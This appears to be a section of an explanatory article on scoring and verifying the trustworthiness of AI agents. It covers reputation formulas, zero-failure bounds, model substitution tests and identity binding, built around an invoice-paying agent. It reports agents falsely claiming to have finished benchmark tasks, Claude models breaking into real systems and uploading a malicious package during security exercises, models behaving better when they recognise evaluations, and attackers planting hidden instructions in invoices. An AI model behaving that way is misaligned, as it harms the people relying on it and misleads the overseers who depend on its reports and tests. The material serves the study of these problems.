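|---|---|---|
| Verification status | 25% | Share of signature checks passed |
| Uptime and availability | 15% | Response to health checks |
| Action success rate | 15% | Share of actions completed |
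| Security alerts | 15% | Active alerts, weighted by severity |
| Compliance | 10% | Adherence to a framework |
| Execution isolation | 10% | How well a sandbox or similar barrier separates the agent from other software |
| Age and history | 5% | Length and content of the operating record |
| Drift detection | 3% | Consistency with past behaviour |
| User feedback | 2% | Ratings from people |

Fane requires the identity provider's server to compute the score from independently verifiable inputs, and an agent cannot report its own score. Hood similarly recommends giving no weight to an agent's statements about itself. Two providers could still give the same agent different scores, because Fane does not specify how to convert inputs such as a set of security alerts into a value between 0 and 1.

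The total is the sum of weight × factor score × confidence, where confidence runs from 0 for no data to 1 for sufficient data. The provider drops any factor with no data and redistributes its weight among the others. This method treats new agents very differently than AGTP-TRUST does. An agent with data only for signature checks and uptime, and perfect results on both, would score 1.0 before completing any jobs.

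Under this formula, an agent's first successes can also lower its score. Suppose an agent has perfect scores and full data on every factor except action success, for which it has no data. The provider drops that factor, and the total is 1.0. The agent then succeeds at its first few jobs, which raises confidence in that factor to 0.1. The factor now contributes only 0.015 of a possible 0.15, and the total falls to 0.865. Dividing the sum by the total of weight × confidence would prevent this.

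Both specifications are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and which expire after six months unless someone updates them. They are not official standards, and the IETF has not endorsed them. Hood's latest version, number 03, dates from 30 October 2026. Fane's, number 02, dates from 6 August and uses the same scoring formula as the July version, Fane's (2026) *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*. The July version is labelled "Standards Track", but this reflects only the author's intention.

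### One catastrophic payment

If the invoice agent's 201st job is a $50,000 payment to a fraudster, its beta score falls from 0.995 to 0.990. Mishandling a $50 stationery bill would lower the score by the same amount.

The OpenA2A AIP score might fall even less. If the provider counts the payment as a failed action, the action success rate falls by about half a percentage point and the total score by less than 0.001. But the rate measures the share of actions completed, and the agent did complete the payment, so the score might not fall at all. An angry client's rating affects a factor with a weight of only 2%. A security alert could lower the score more, by up to the full 15% weight of the security factor.

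Fane also sets a 20% penalty for a critical violation, such as attempting a financial action outside the agent's declared capabilities. The invoice agent declares that it makes payments, so paying the wrong supplier may not count as a critical violation. Even if it did, the penalty alone would leave an otherwise perfect agent at 0.80, within the range Fane describes as normal operations. The provider can also suspend an agent for violating a policy, which in this case would protect clients much better than the score.

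One remedy is to weight jobs by value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest. If each $50 counts as one unit, 200 good $50 jobs and one bad $50,000 payment give r = 200 and s = 1,000, and the score falls to 201/1,202, or about 0.17. But a single successful $50,000 payment would also count as 1,000 good outcomes and give a new agent a score of 0.999, even though it is only one piece of evidence.

A cap avoids this problem because it can lower a score but never raise it. *AgentAudit* caps its total when a critical component fails badly. Hood applies his advice about dominance only to provenance and attestation, but he reserves a score of 0 for agents whose behaviour justifies suspension. An issuer could also publish the score alongside the largest loss the agent has caused, so that no average could hide that loss.

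### A record padded with easy jobs

A score that mixes different kinds of work can favour the wrong agent. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a security audit for a $10 million smart contract, a program that controls assets on a blockchain. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. The other has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, according to expert reviewers. If all tasks count equally, the beta formula gives about 0.92 to the first agent and 0.86 to the second, although only the second has expert-reviewed experience of security audits.

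Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each card gives more weight to recent jobs and to those with stronger checks, so an expert's review counts for more than an automated test. The framework is still a design, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure the strength of a check.

Separate cards also leave less evidence on each one. If only ten of the invoice agent's 200 clean jobs involved foreign invoices, its score for that work would be 11/12, or about 0.92, with an uncertainty of 0.17. This is lower than 0.995, but it more fairly reflects what the company knows about how the agent handles foreign invoices.

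An operator can also pad the record deliberately. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

Forgetting makes it more effective to pad a record with easy jobs, because each new job then reduces the weight of past failures as well as diluting them. With λ = 0.98, a failure after 200 clean jobs lowers the invoice agent's score from 0.980 to 0.961. Handling a hundred trivial bills correctly would bring it back to 0.978. Weighting jobs by value would limit this, as long as the operator could not arrange large payments between accounts it controlled.

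### Compliance with the scorer's own rules

A score can also measure how well an agent follows the scorer's rules instead of how well it does its job. Hood calls such a score reflexive. The company can learn from it whether the issuer trusts the agent, but not whether the agent behaves well. Hood recommends prioritising observable evidence, such as how often the agent exceeds its permissions, but compliance is still one of his five dimensions.

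The problem is larger in OpenA2A AIP. Signature checks, uptime, compliance and isolation together make up 60% of the score, and an agent can score perfectly on all four while doing its work badly. An agent that completes none of its jobs, but has perfect scores and full data on the other eight factors, loses only the 15% for action success. Its score of 0.85 is again within the range for normal operations.

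Measures such as uptime are useful, since a company that uses an agent to pay invoices needs it to be available when they are due. But in a weighted sum, good uptime can offset bad payments. The company would learn more from the agent's payment error rate, and the number of jobs used to calculate it, than from the total score.

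## How much a clean record proves

The invoice agent has made no payment errors in 200 jobs. Its true error rate is probably above zero, because a record this short can easily miss a rare error. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the true rate if the 200 jobs are a fair sample of the agent's work.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent fails on each job with the same probability p, and one job's result does not affect another's. The chance of n clean jobs is then (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on 5% of jobs would complete 200 jobs without a failure less than once in 28,000 attempts, so a clean record of that length all but rules out a failure rate that high. An agent that fails on 0.5% of jobs would do so 37% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence against that rate.

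The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Clean jobs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 50 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Less than a day |
| 200 | 1.5% | 4 days |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 40 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 600 days |

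*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of risk in agents that work through many steps, traces the method to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would turn up at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior. With the uniform prior behind the beta formula, the answer is almost the same, as if the record were one job longer.

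If one of the 200 jobs had failed, the bound would be 2.35% instead of 1.5%, and the agent would need about 118 more clean jobs to bring it back down.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

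Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what failure-free running predicts. For an observer with no prior opinion of the software, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. Something similar is true of jobs. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next m jobs all go well after n clean ones is

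(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The invoice agent has a beta score of 0.995, but it has only a 50% chance of completing its next 200 jobs without a failure, and a 17% chance of completing its next 1,000 without one.

An invoice agent does not have to meet aircraft standards, and the company can test it faster than it would use it, a possibility Butler and Finelli consider. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check even the paper's one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 invoices for which it already knows the correct payment.

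The same problem now arises with language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically show no failures. This test cannot show whether further training made a failure rarer, because neither version fails during the test. The paper proposes altering the model so that the failure becomes common, measuring its rate there and calculating the original rate from the result. This method works for one specified failure on a given prompt, and it requires adjusting the model's raw scores, which a company that reaches an agent over the internet cannot do.

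Rare failures matter because agents do so much work. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. A company that pays 20,000 invoices a year should expect 300 bad payments a year at a failure rate of 1.5%, and two at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

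### What prior evidence can add

An assessor may have knowledge beyond the test results, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that knowledge without exaggerating it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

Ordinary Bayesian methods need a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors seldom have grounds for one that detailed, and choosing one for convenience can make the result unjustifiably optimistic. The conservative method needs much less, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal, ε. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

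Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ in the goal and wants to show that the failure rate is below p. After a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at p. Bayes' rule then gives the assessor's confidence after n clean jobs:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here is what the formula requires if the company wants 95% confidence that the invoice agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs:

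| Prior evidence | Clean jobs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower | 830 |
| None (zero-failure bound) | 2,995 |
| 10% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

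With this method, no amount of clean driving can support a claim better than the goal the assessor started with. The assessor also needs a basis for the prior confidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the history of similar systems, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The invoice agent has none of these so far, and its operator's assurances are no substitute.

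Littlewood and Strigini had already doubted that anyone could justify very strong priors for complex software. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to expect a million hours without failure after only a thousand hours of testing has to believe that almost from the start. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will still be too high to verify. Their method can reduce the number of test invoices the company needs by a few thousand, but a short record still can't show that an agent is nearly perfect.

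### Whether the jobs were independent

All these calculations treat the 200 jobs as 200 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the invoices came from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and every supplier uses its own layout. If the agent reads a given layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time, the record contains only 20 independent results. The upper bound is then 14% of layouts rather than 1.5% of jobs.

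Software failures often cluster. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) mention two causes: a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and difficult inputs can arrive one after another. Agents have a further cause of clustering, because each step depends on the text of the steps before it (*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, 2026).

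An agent's correct steps can make a later mistake more likely. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with and without a history of correct steps. For several models, including Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.8-27B, the history made the agent more likely to release a restricted item that resembled permitted ones. If the invoice agent did its 200 jobs in separate sessions, its record may be weak evidence of how it will handle the fiftieth invoice in one long session.

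More clean results can lower confidence in a system when the tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao imagine an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the tests are certainly independent, every clean result raises the assessor's confidence. But if the assessor suspects that failures cluster, confidence rises at first and eventually falls as clean results accumulate. A very long clean record could mean that the tests were too easy or that the checker was missing failures. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few isolated failures would support more confidence than none, because they are evidence against clustering.

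The effect disappears if the software might be entirely free of faults. That is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system, but not for a language model.

Independence also matters when one agent checks another. If the invoice agent and a reviewing agent each have 200 clean jobs, multiplying 1.5% by 1.5% suggests that both will fail on the same invoice only about once in 4,500 jobs, but this calculation is valid only if their failures are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that if nothing is known about how the failures depend on one another, separate tests of the parts prove no more than a test of the whole. Two agents built on the same language model could easily misread the same invoice. Littlewood and Strigini found shared failures even in programs written by separate teams, since an input that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

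### Whether the clean jobs were really clean

A clean job is good evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. Suppose the company's clients catch half of all bad payments. The record then bounds only the rate of failures that clients catch, so the upper bound on the true rate doubles to 3%. If they catch one in five, it rises to about 7.4%. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, such as a slightly inflated bill, no number of clean jobs can bound how often it happens.

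The record also has to show what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene, for example by braking. If a log shows only that the software failed, an assessor cannot tell whether it braked needlessly or did not brake when it should have. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Some results are hard to label, because a safe stop does not prove that the car needed to brake. Similarly, if the invoice agent refuses to pay a suspicious bill, the company may never learn whether the bill was genuine. Salako and Muhammad assume correct labels, so their calculations do not cover this uncertainty.

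A model's failure rate can also depend on what counts as a failure. In the repeated-inference study, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's outputs were gibberish, while Gemma produced almost none. But Gemma failed to refuse requests in 14.1% of its outputs. Not counting gibberish would make GPT-OSS look more reliable than it is, and not counting failures to refuse would do the same for Gemma.

Sediqin and colleagues measured how often a recorded success was actually a success. They used 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs that programs grade against expert answers. Five agent configurations each attempted every task once, and the researchers could rerun the grader on the saved output for 97 of the tasks. For each configuration, between two and nine recorded passes became failures when regraded.

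The researchers also checked where each correct answer came from. For every value in the answer, they searched the agent's log for a command that had produced it or a file that contained it. If they found neither, or if the agent had copied a value it was supposed to compute, they marked the run as having no traceable computation. Claude Opus 5 had no traceable computation in 1 of its 22 recorded passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in 10 of its 21. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored full marks with a value that it was supposed to calculate but that appeared in the instructions. When the researchers repeated that task five times, it passed three times and failed twice.

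Language models made many of these judgements by majority vote. For two configurations, the researchers checked all 63 such verdicts by hand, including failed runs, and agreed with every one. The method is more likely to miss invented answers than to accuse honest runs. When the researchers planted answers in the output of clean runs, the method caught 36 of the 38 that had no source in the log, but only 2 of the 45 that a script had written. A run without traceable computation is not necessarily an attempt to cheat.

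The agents' own reports are a poor way to fill the gaps, because the five configurations often falsely claimed to have finished. Three newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, did so less often, on between 4 and 13 of the 97 tasks each, but a record that relied on such claims would still count some failed jobs as clean.

### Who chose the jobs

A record can mislead even when every label is right, if someone chose which jobs to include. Benchmarks show how easily this happens. In the same study, when the five repeats of a recorded pass gave mixed results, they scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average than the recorded run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this drop is inevitable, since a run that has already passed has little room to improve. But the drop also means a single recorded pass overstates what the agent can do reliably. In a larger set of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6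 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

An operator can produce a clean record by choosing where to start counting. An agent that fails on 2% of jobs, which is worse than the 1.5% bound, needs about 2,800 jobs on average to complete a streak of 200 clean ones, or eight weeks at 50 jobs a day. If the operator then publishes only the streak, the company will see the same record as before, and its 95% bound will be wrong.

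Choosing when to stop counting does less harm than choosing when to start. If the operator counts from the first job and stops while the record is still clean, the bound on the failure rate remains valid, because an agent with a high failure rate would rarely have got that far without failing. The company should therefore ask for the results of every job since the agent began work, including any the operator considers trials.

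Selection can also happen without dishonesty. If 1,000 agents on a marketplace each fail on 2% of jobs, about 18 of them will have no failures in their first 200 jobs. A client who sorts the list by failure rate will find those 18 at the top, although they are no better than the other 982.

### When the next job is different

The bound applies to jobs like those in the record. Salako and Zhao stress that tests must draw each kind of input as often as it occurs in real use, a mix that test designers call the operational profile. If only ten of the invoice agent's 200 jobs involved foreign invoices, the upper bound on its failure rate for foreign invoices is 26%. A company that pays mostly foreign suppliers should use that figure.

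Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to test software in one setting and predict its reliability in another. They pointed out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Zhao and colleagues later calculated how much new testing a change of setting might require. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed in one city. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original requirement because the assessor had good evidence about the car's safety in the first city, but only a loose comparison for the second.

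Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which models faced new conditions that nobody had thought to test. In four incidents (seven runs in total), Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

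Anthropic had tested these models before release, but never on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs are a tiny fraction of all that work. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

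These percentages probably overstate the danger, because the program that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Still, the contrast shows that a failure can be extremely rare overall but common under particular conditions. Some models also show signs of recognising evaluations, and Anthropic warns that they may behave better when they do.

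### An attacker looks for the worst input

An agent's average failure rate on ordinary clients' invoices is a poor guide to its security, because a fraudster chooses invoices to make the agent fail.

Suppose a share w of ordinary invoices has some unusual feature, and the agent fails on a fraction f of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least w × f, so if the record shows that the overall rate is below b, f must be below b/w. For a feature found on half of all invoices, the 1.5% bound limits f to 3%. For a feature found on one invoice in 1,000, b/w is 1,500%, which sets no limit. The agent could pay the wrong account every time it sees that feature and still have a good chance of completing 200 ordinary jobs without a failure.

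A fraudster who discovers the feature can put it on every invoice. The agent's failure rate on those invoices is then 100%, although the agent hasn't changed. A longer record helps only a little. After 30,000 clean jobs, the company could rule out total failure on a feature that appears on one invoice in 1,000, but not on a feature that appears on one in 100,000. A fraudster can also invent a feature that no ordinary invoice has, such as a hidden instruction, and a record of ordinary work contains no evidence of how the agent would handle it.

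The attacker does not need a trick that works every time, either. If each fraudulent invoice has an independent 1% chance of being paid, someone who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of receiving at least one payment. The company could hire people to attack the agent before relying on it, and would learn a good deal from any attack that worked. If none worked, the company would know only that the agent had withstood the methods the testers tried.

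## Whether the record still describes the same agent

The invoice agent's 200 clean jobs are evidence about the software that did them. If the operator has changed that software since, the 1.5% bound may describe an agent that no longer exists. The company can't tell from the agent's name, because an operator can replace almost everything about an agent and keep the name.

### What can change behind a fixed name

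Six things largely determine how an agent behaves:

| Component | A change that could affect the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training | A new model misreads handwritten amounts |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | The operator deletes an instruction to check bank details |
| Tools | The agent gains the ability to send email |
| Memory | A note from an old job leads the agent to treat a supplier as approved |
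| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes unusual actions more likely |
| Operator | A new owner steers business towards its own firms |

The agent's name, signing key and registry token can stay the same through all six changes. An operator can sign a new card with the old key, and a web address leads to whatever software the operator runs there. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDID* that authentication checks an agent's long-term identifier, not its state during the interaction. They propose an extra challenge that requires the agent to give evidence of its current context and workload before work begins.

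Whether an altered agent is still "the same" depends on why someone is asking. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a lasting agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model and the server as replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity, memory and task history. This continuity matters to a user with unfinished work, but Zhao and Zhao state that it does not show that the agent behaves as before, which is what the invoice company needs to know.

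### A new model

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested what happens when an operator swaps an agent's model but keeps everything else the same. They gave three models the same persona, the same memories of resisting pressure and the same rules. Each model then made 96 multiple-choice workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields, and a follow-up message challenged its first answer to each. With repeats and variations, the experiment had 5,760 runs.

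After the challenge, Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. Rerunning the same model changed its result by less than one percentage point. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM but kept the agent's name would therefore have roughly doubled its rate of violations. Asking the agent whether it was committed to the rules would not have revealed this, because every model expressed a strong commitment in every run. A note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should hold to its principles made no clear difference.

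Kang and colleagues conclude that some swaps preserve behaviour, since GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, so the true difference could be more than twice the invoice agent's 1.5% bound.

After a model change, the old record is a reason to expect decent work, but it cannot be used to bound the new failure rate. A rating service could account for this by keeping only a fraction of the old counts. If it kept 10% of the 200 clean jobs, the beta score would fall from 0.995 to 21/22, or about 0.955, and the uncertainty would rise from 0.01 to 0.09. Nobody has established the right fraction, and it probably differs between pairs of models. The company would learn more by running both versions on the same test invoices.

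### A cheaper model behind the same address

A model can also change without the operator's knowledge if the operator rents it from someone else. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) from three such services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies with the typical replies of known models. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

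A fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence, and a drop in accuracy can have causes other than a swapped model. Still, an agent that switched to one of these resellers could suddenly get much worse. Its earlier record should not count for jobs that a substitute model handles. A supplier may also send only some jobs to the cheaper model. If it diverts 10% of jobs and the substitute fails on a fifth of those, these failures alone affect 2% of all jobs.

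### New tools and growing memory

When an agent gains a tool, much of its record stays relevant, but only to work that doesn't involve the tool. If the invoice agent could not send email during its 200 jobs, it had no chance to email a supplier's bank details to the wrong person, so the old bound can't cover that failure. The bound may not fully cover ordinary payments either, since the model now has another possible action on every job. The operator could keep more of the record relevant by switching the tool off for work that doesn't need it.

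Memory changes with every job, so resetting the record each time would leave no record. Ordinary memory growth should leave most of the agent's record in place, with more weight on recent jobs. A wiped or imported memory is a bigger change. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the persona and memories together raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. They also cite a study by Goyal and Ray of memories carried through a model upgrade. Notes in a fixed format transferred reliably, while compressed free-text notes shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, up or down depending on the direction of the model change.

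### Sold identities and copies

A buyer can acquire a good record along with an agent. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the proposed registry standard, each agent is a transferable token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and can have its registration file updated. A transfer clears the agent's payment wallet, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, but the feedback stays with the token.

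Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents had been transferred, for a total of 1,961 transfers. These figures don't show that people were trading reputations. Owners may have been moving tokens between their own wallets, and 83% of the transfers took place within about a day and a half of the first registration, before most agents could have earned a reputation worth buying.

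*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would block all transfers to stop owners from selling an earned reputation. An owner might still sell the private key that controls the account, but the buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy.

When an agent is sold, its record should still count as evidence of its competence if the buyer can show that the software is unchanged. But the record should not count as evidence of the buyer's honesty, because it was the seller who ran the agent when the record was made.

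Zhao and Zhao note that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies hold the same identifier. Their design gives one copy at a time the authority to continue the agent's work and makes cooperating systems reject the other. The design can't stop a hostile copy that has its own working credentials. A fresh copy with the same model, prompt, tools and memory should perform like the original at first, so the original's error rate is good evidence of the copy's. Once the copies build up different memories, each needs its own record. If a different operator runs the copy, the original operator's good conduct shouldn't count in the copy's favor.

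### What technical evidence can prove

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If each entry in the record included hashes of the agent's code, prompt and settings, the company could check whether the files it was being offered matched the ones recorded for the 200 jobs. It would still have to trust that the server had run those files. An operator that rents its model, as most do, can't hash the model's weights because it never receives them.

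A version-bound credential ties a certificate to one release. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in October, requires a new version number and a new certificate for every change to an agent's software. A registrar checks that the operator controls the web domain, then records the release in a public log. This proves which version the operator declared and when. If the operator swaps the model without declaring the change, the old certificate stays valid.

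The April draft of ANS leaves checks on an agent's running software to future work, but supporters of the standard promise more. The Linux Foundation (2026), announcing its plan to launch the standard in June, said that users could verify whether an agent's code remains unchanged. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) makes the same claim about an agent's software. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and helped develop ANS.

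Remote attestation is one such check. A processor with a protected area hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The company verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it examined. It also sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed message, so that the operator can't reuse an old one. This is strong evidence of what the machine loaded, provided the chip is secure. But it covers only the attested machine, so if the agent calls a model on another company's server, that server needs its own attestation.

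Tamper-evident logs protect the record itself. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of agent actions built as a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. A short proof, 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, can then show that an entry belongs to the log. Another proof can show that a later log extends an earlier one without altering it. An operator with full control of the computer could still rebuild the entire log with a different history. Trusted hardware would make that harder, and an outsider who had kept an earlier root could detect it. Neither safeguard would show that the agent's entry "paid the right supplier" was true.

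### Testing for a substituted model

Without access to the server, an auditor can look for a substitute in the text it returns. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs about 200 ordinary requests, with one reply to each. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising that model finds each reply:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

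Here s_t is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the advertised model. A reply from the advertised model should usually have a z near zero, while one from another model may contain several tokens that raise z.

Honest providers also use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the z values of all the replies together. So the auditor picks the temperature that brings the total of the z values closest to zero, then counts the replies that still have a z above 3. Exceeding a limit of five to eight such replies in 200, depending on the model and the type of request, counts as evidence of substitution. The researchers set these limits by running the advertised models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

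They tried the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest providers that answered 10% of requests with a different model. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

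Earlier methods struggled with partial substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that model equality testing did no better than chance when 20% of a provider's replies came from another model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that uses prompts resembling normal traffic, so that a provider cannot spot the audit and answer it with the real model. Mei and colleagues included adapted versions of both methods in their main comparison, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions.

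The new test is worst at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model. In one setup it detected this no more than 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older release. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT. And it can flag a hidden system prompt as a different model. One provider openly adds its own prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with longer ones. Almost every agent has such a prompt, so the test suits an operator checking its model supplier better than a company checking an agent. A service can also change after it passes an audit, as Zhang and colleagues warn of the resellers.

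### Tight and loose binding

Even a rating service that knows about every change has to decide when to start a new record. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of model should expire the earlier evidence and trigger a new round of checks. This keeps the record accurate but short. An agent that does 50 jobs a day and changes every two weeks completes 700 jobs per version. Even if none fail, 700 jobs can only show that the failure rate is below about 0.43%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 60 days without a change, longer than any version lasts. Operators would also have a reason to delay security fixes, to avoid restarting their record.

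Courtney and colleagues suggest a looser approach, attaching reputation to the agent's domain name, which stays the same across versions. The record then grows long, but a bad update may barely lower the score. Suppose an agent has completed 2,000 jobs without a failure and a new version fails on 5 of its first 100. The combined failure rate is 0.24%, and the beta score is still 0.997, although the new version fails about 5% of the time.

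By contrast, the scoring scheme in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* penalizes a lack of updates. A skill's score halves about every 69 days without one, because old software accumulates unpatched weaknesses, and an update triggers a new evaluation. The same update can therefore restore a score under this scheme and erase one under another.

A service could publish both the long record for the name and the short one for the current version. The company could then use the short record to bound the failure rate and the long one to judge how past updates turned out.

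### Attaching reputation to the operator

The operator decides when to change the model, which tools to add and how much testing to do first. Its past updates are therefore relevant to its next one, even when the software is new, but they are a small sample. If 20 past updates did no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of harmful updates is still 14%.

Courtney and colleagues let operators register a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation, so that a rating service can combine the records of all its agents. A combined record would make it harder for an operator to escape a bad reputation by renaming an agent. The registrar also looks for changes of control, for example by monitoring who owns the domain. That could catch the case Sine describes, where a supplier buys a purchasing agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's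 products. But if the supplier bought the company that runs the agent, the domain's owner and the identifier could stay the same.

An operator's reputation is also an imprecise guide to the quality of any one of its agents. A firm with an excellent customer-service agent could launch a poor invoice agent with a high score, while a newcomer's better invoice agent would start with none. Independent tests and small trial jobs would let newcomers show how well their agents work, if relying parties were willing to pay for them.

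Individuals would give up more privacy than companies if they were publicly linked to all of their agents, because the link could expose their clients, their income and the kinds of work they do. But Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 resellers they identified were run by individuals without transparent identity information, which shows why clients might want names. A lasting pseudonym would reveal less, but its owner could abandon it after misconduct. A rating service could instead verify the operator's legal identity and keep it private, but clients would then have to trust the service to recognise the same person under a new name.

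## Trust models from peer-to-peer networks and distributed systems

The company could ask other businesses about the invoice agent, but it may not know whether to trust those businesses either. Users of file-sharing networks had the same problem in the early 2000s, when they downloaded files from strangers on the recommendation of other strangers. Designers of secure websites, online communities and fault-tolerant computers addressed versions of this problem too, and agent scoring uses ideas from all of their work.

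### How EigenTrust combines opinions

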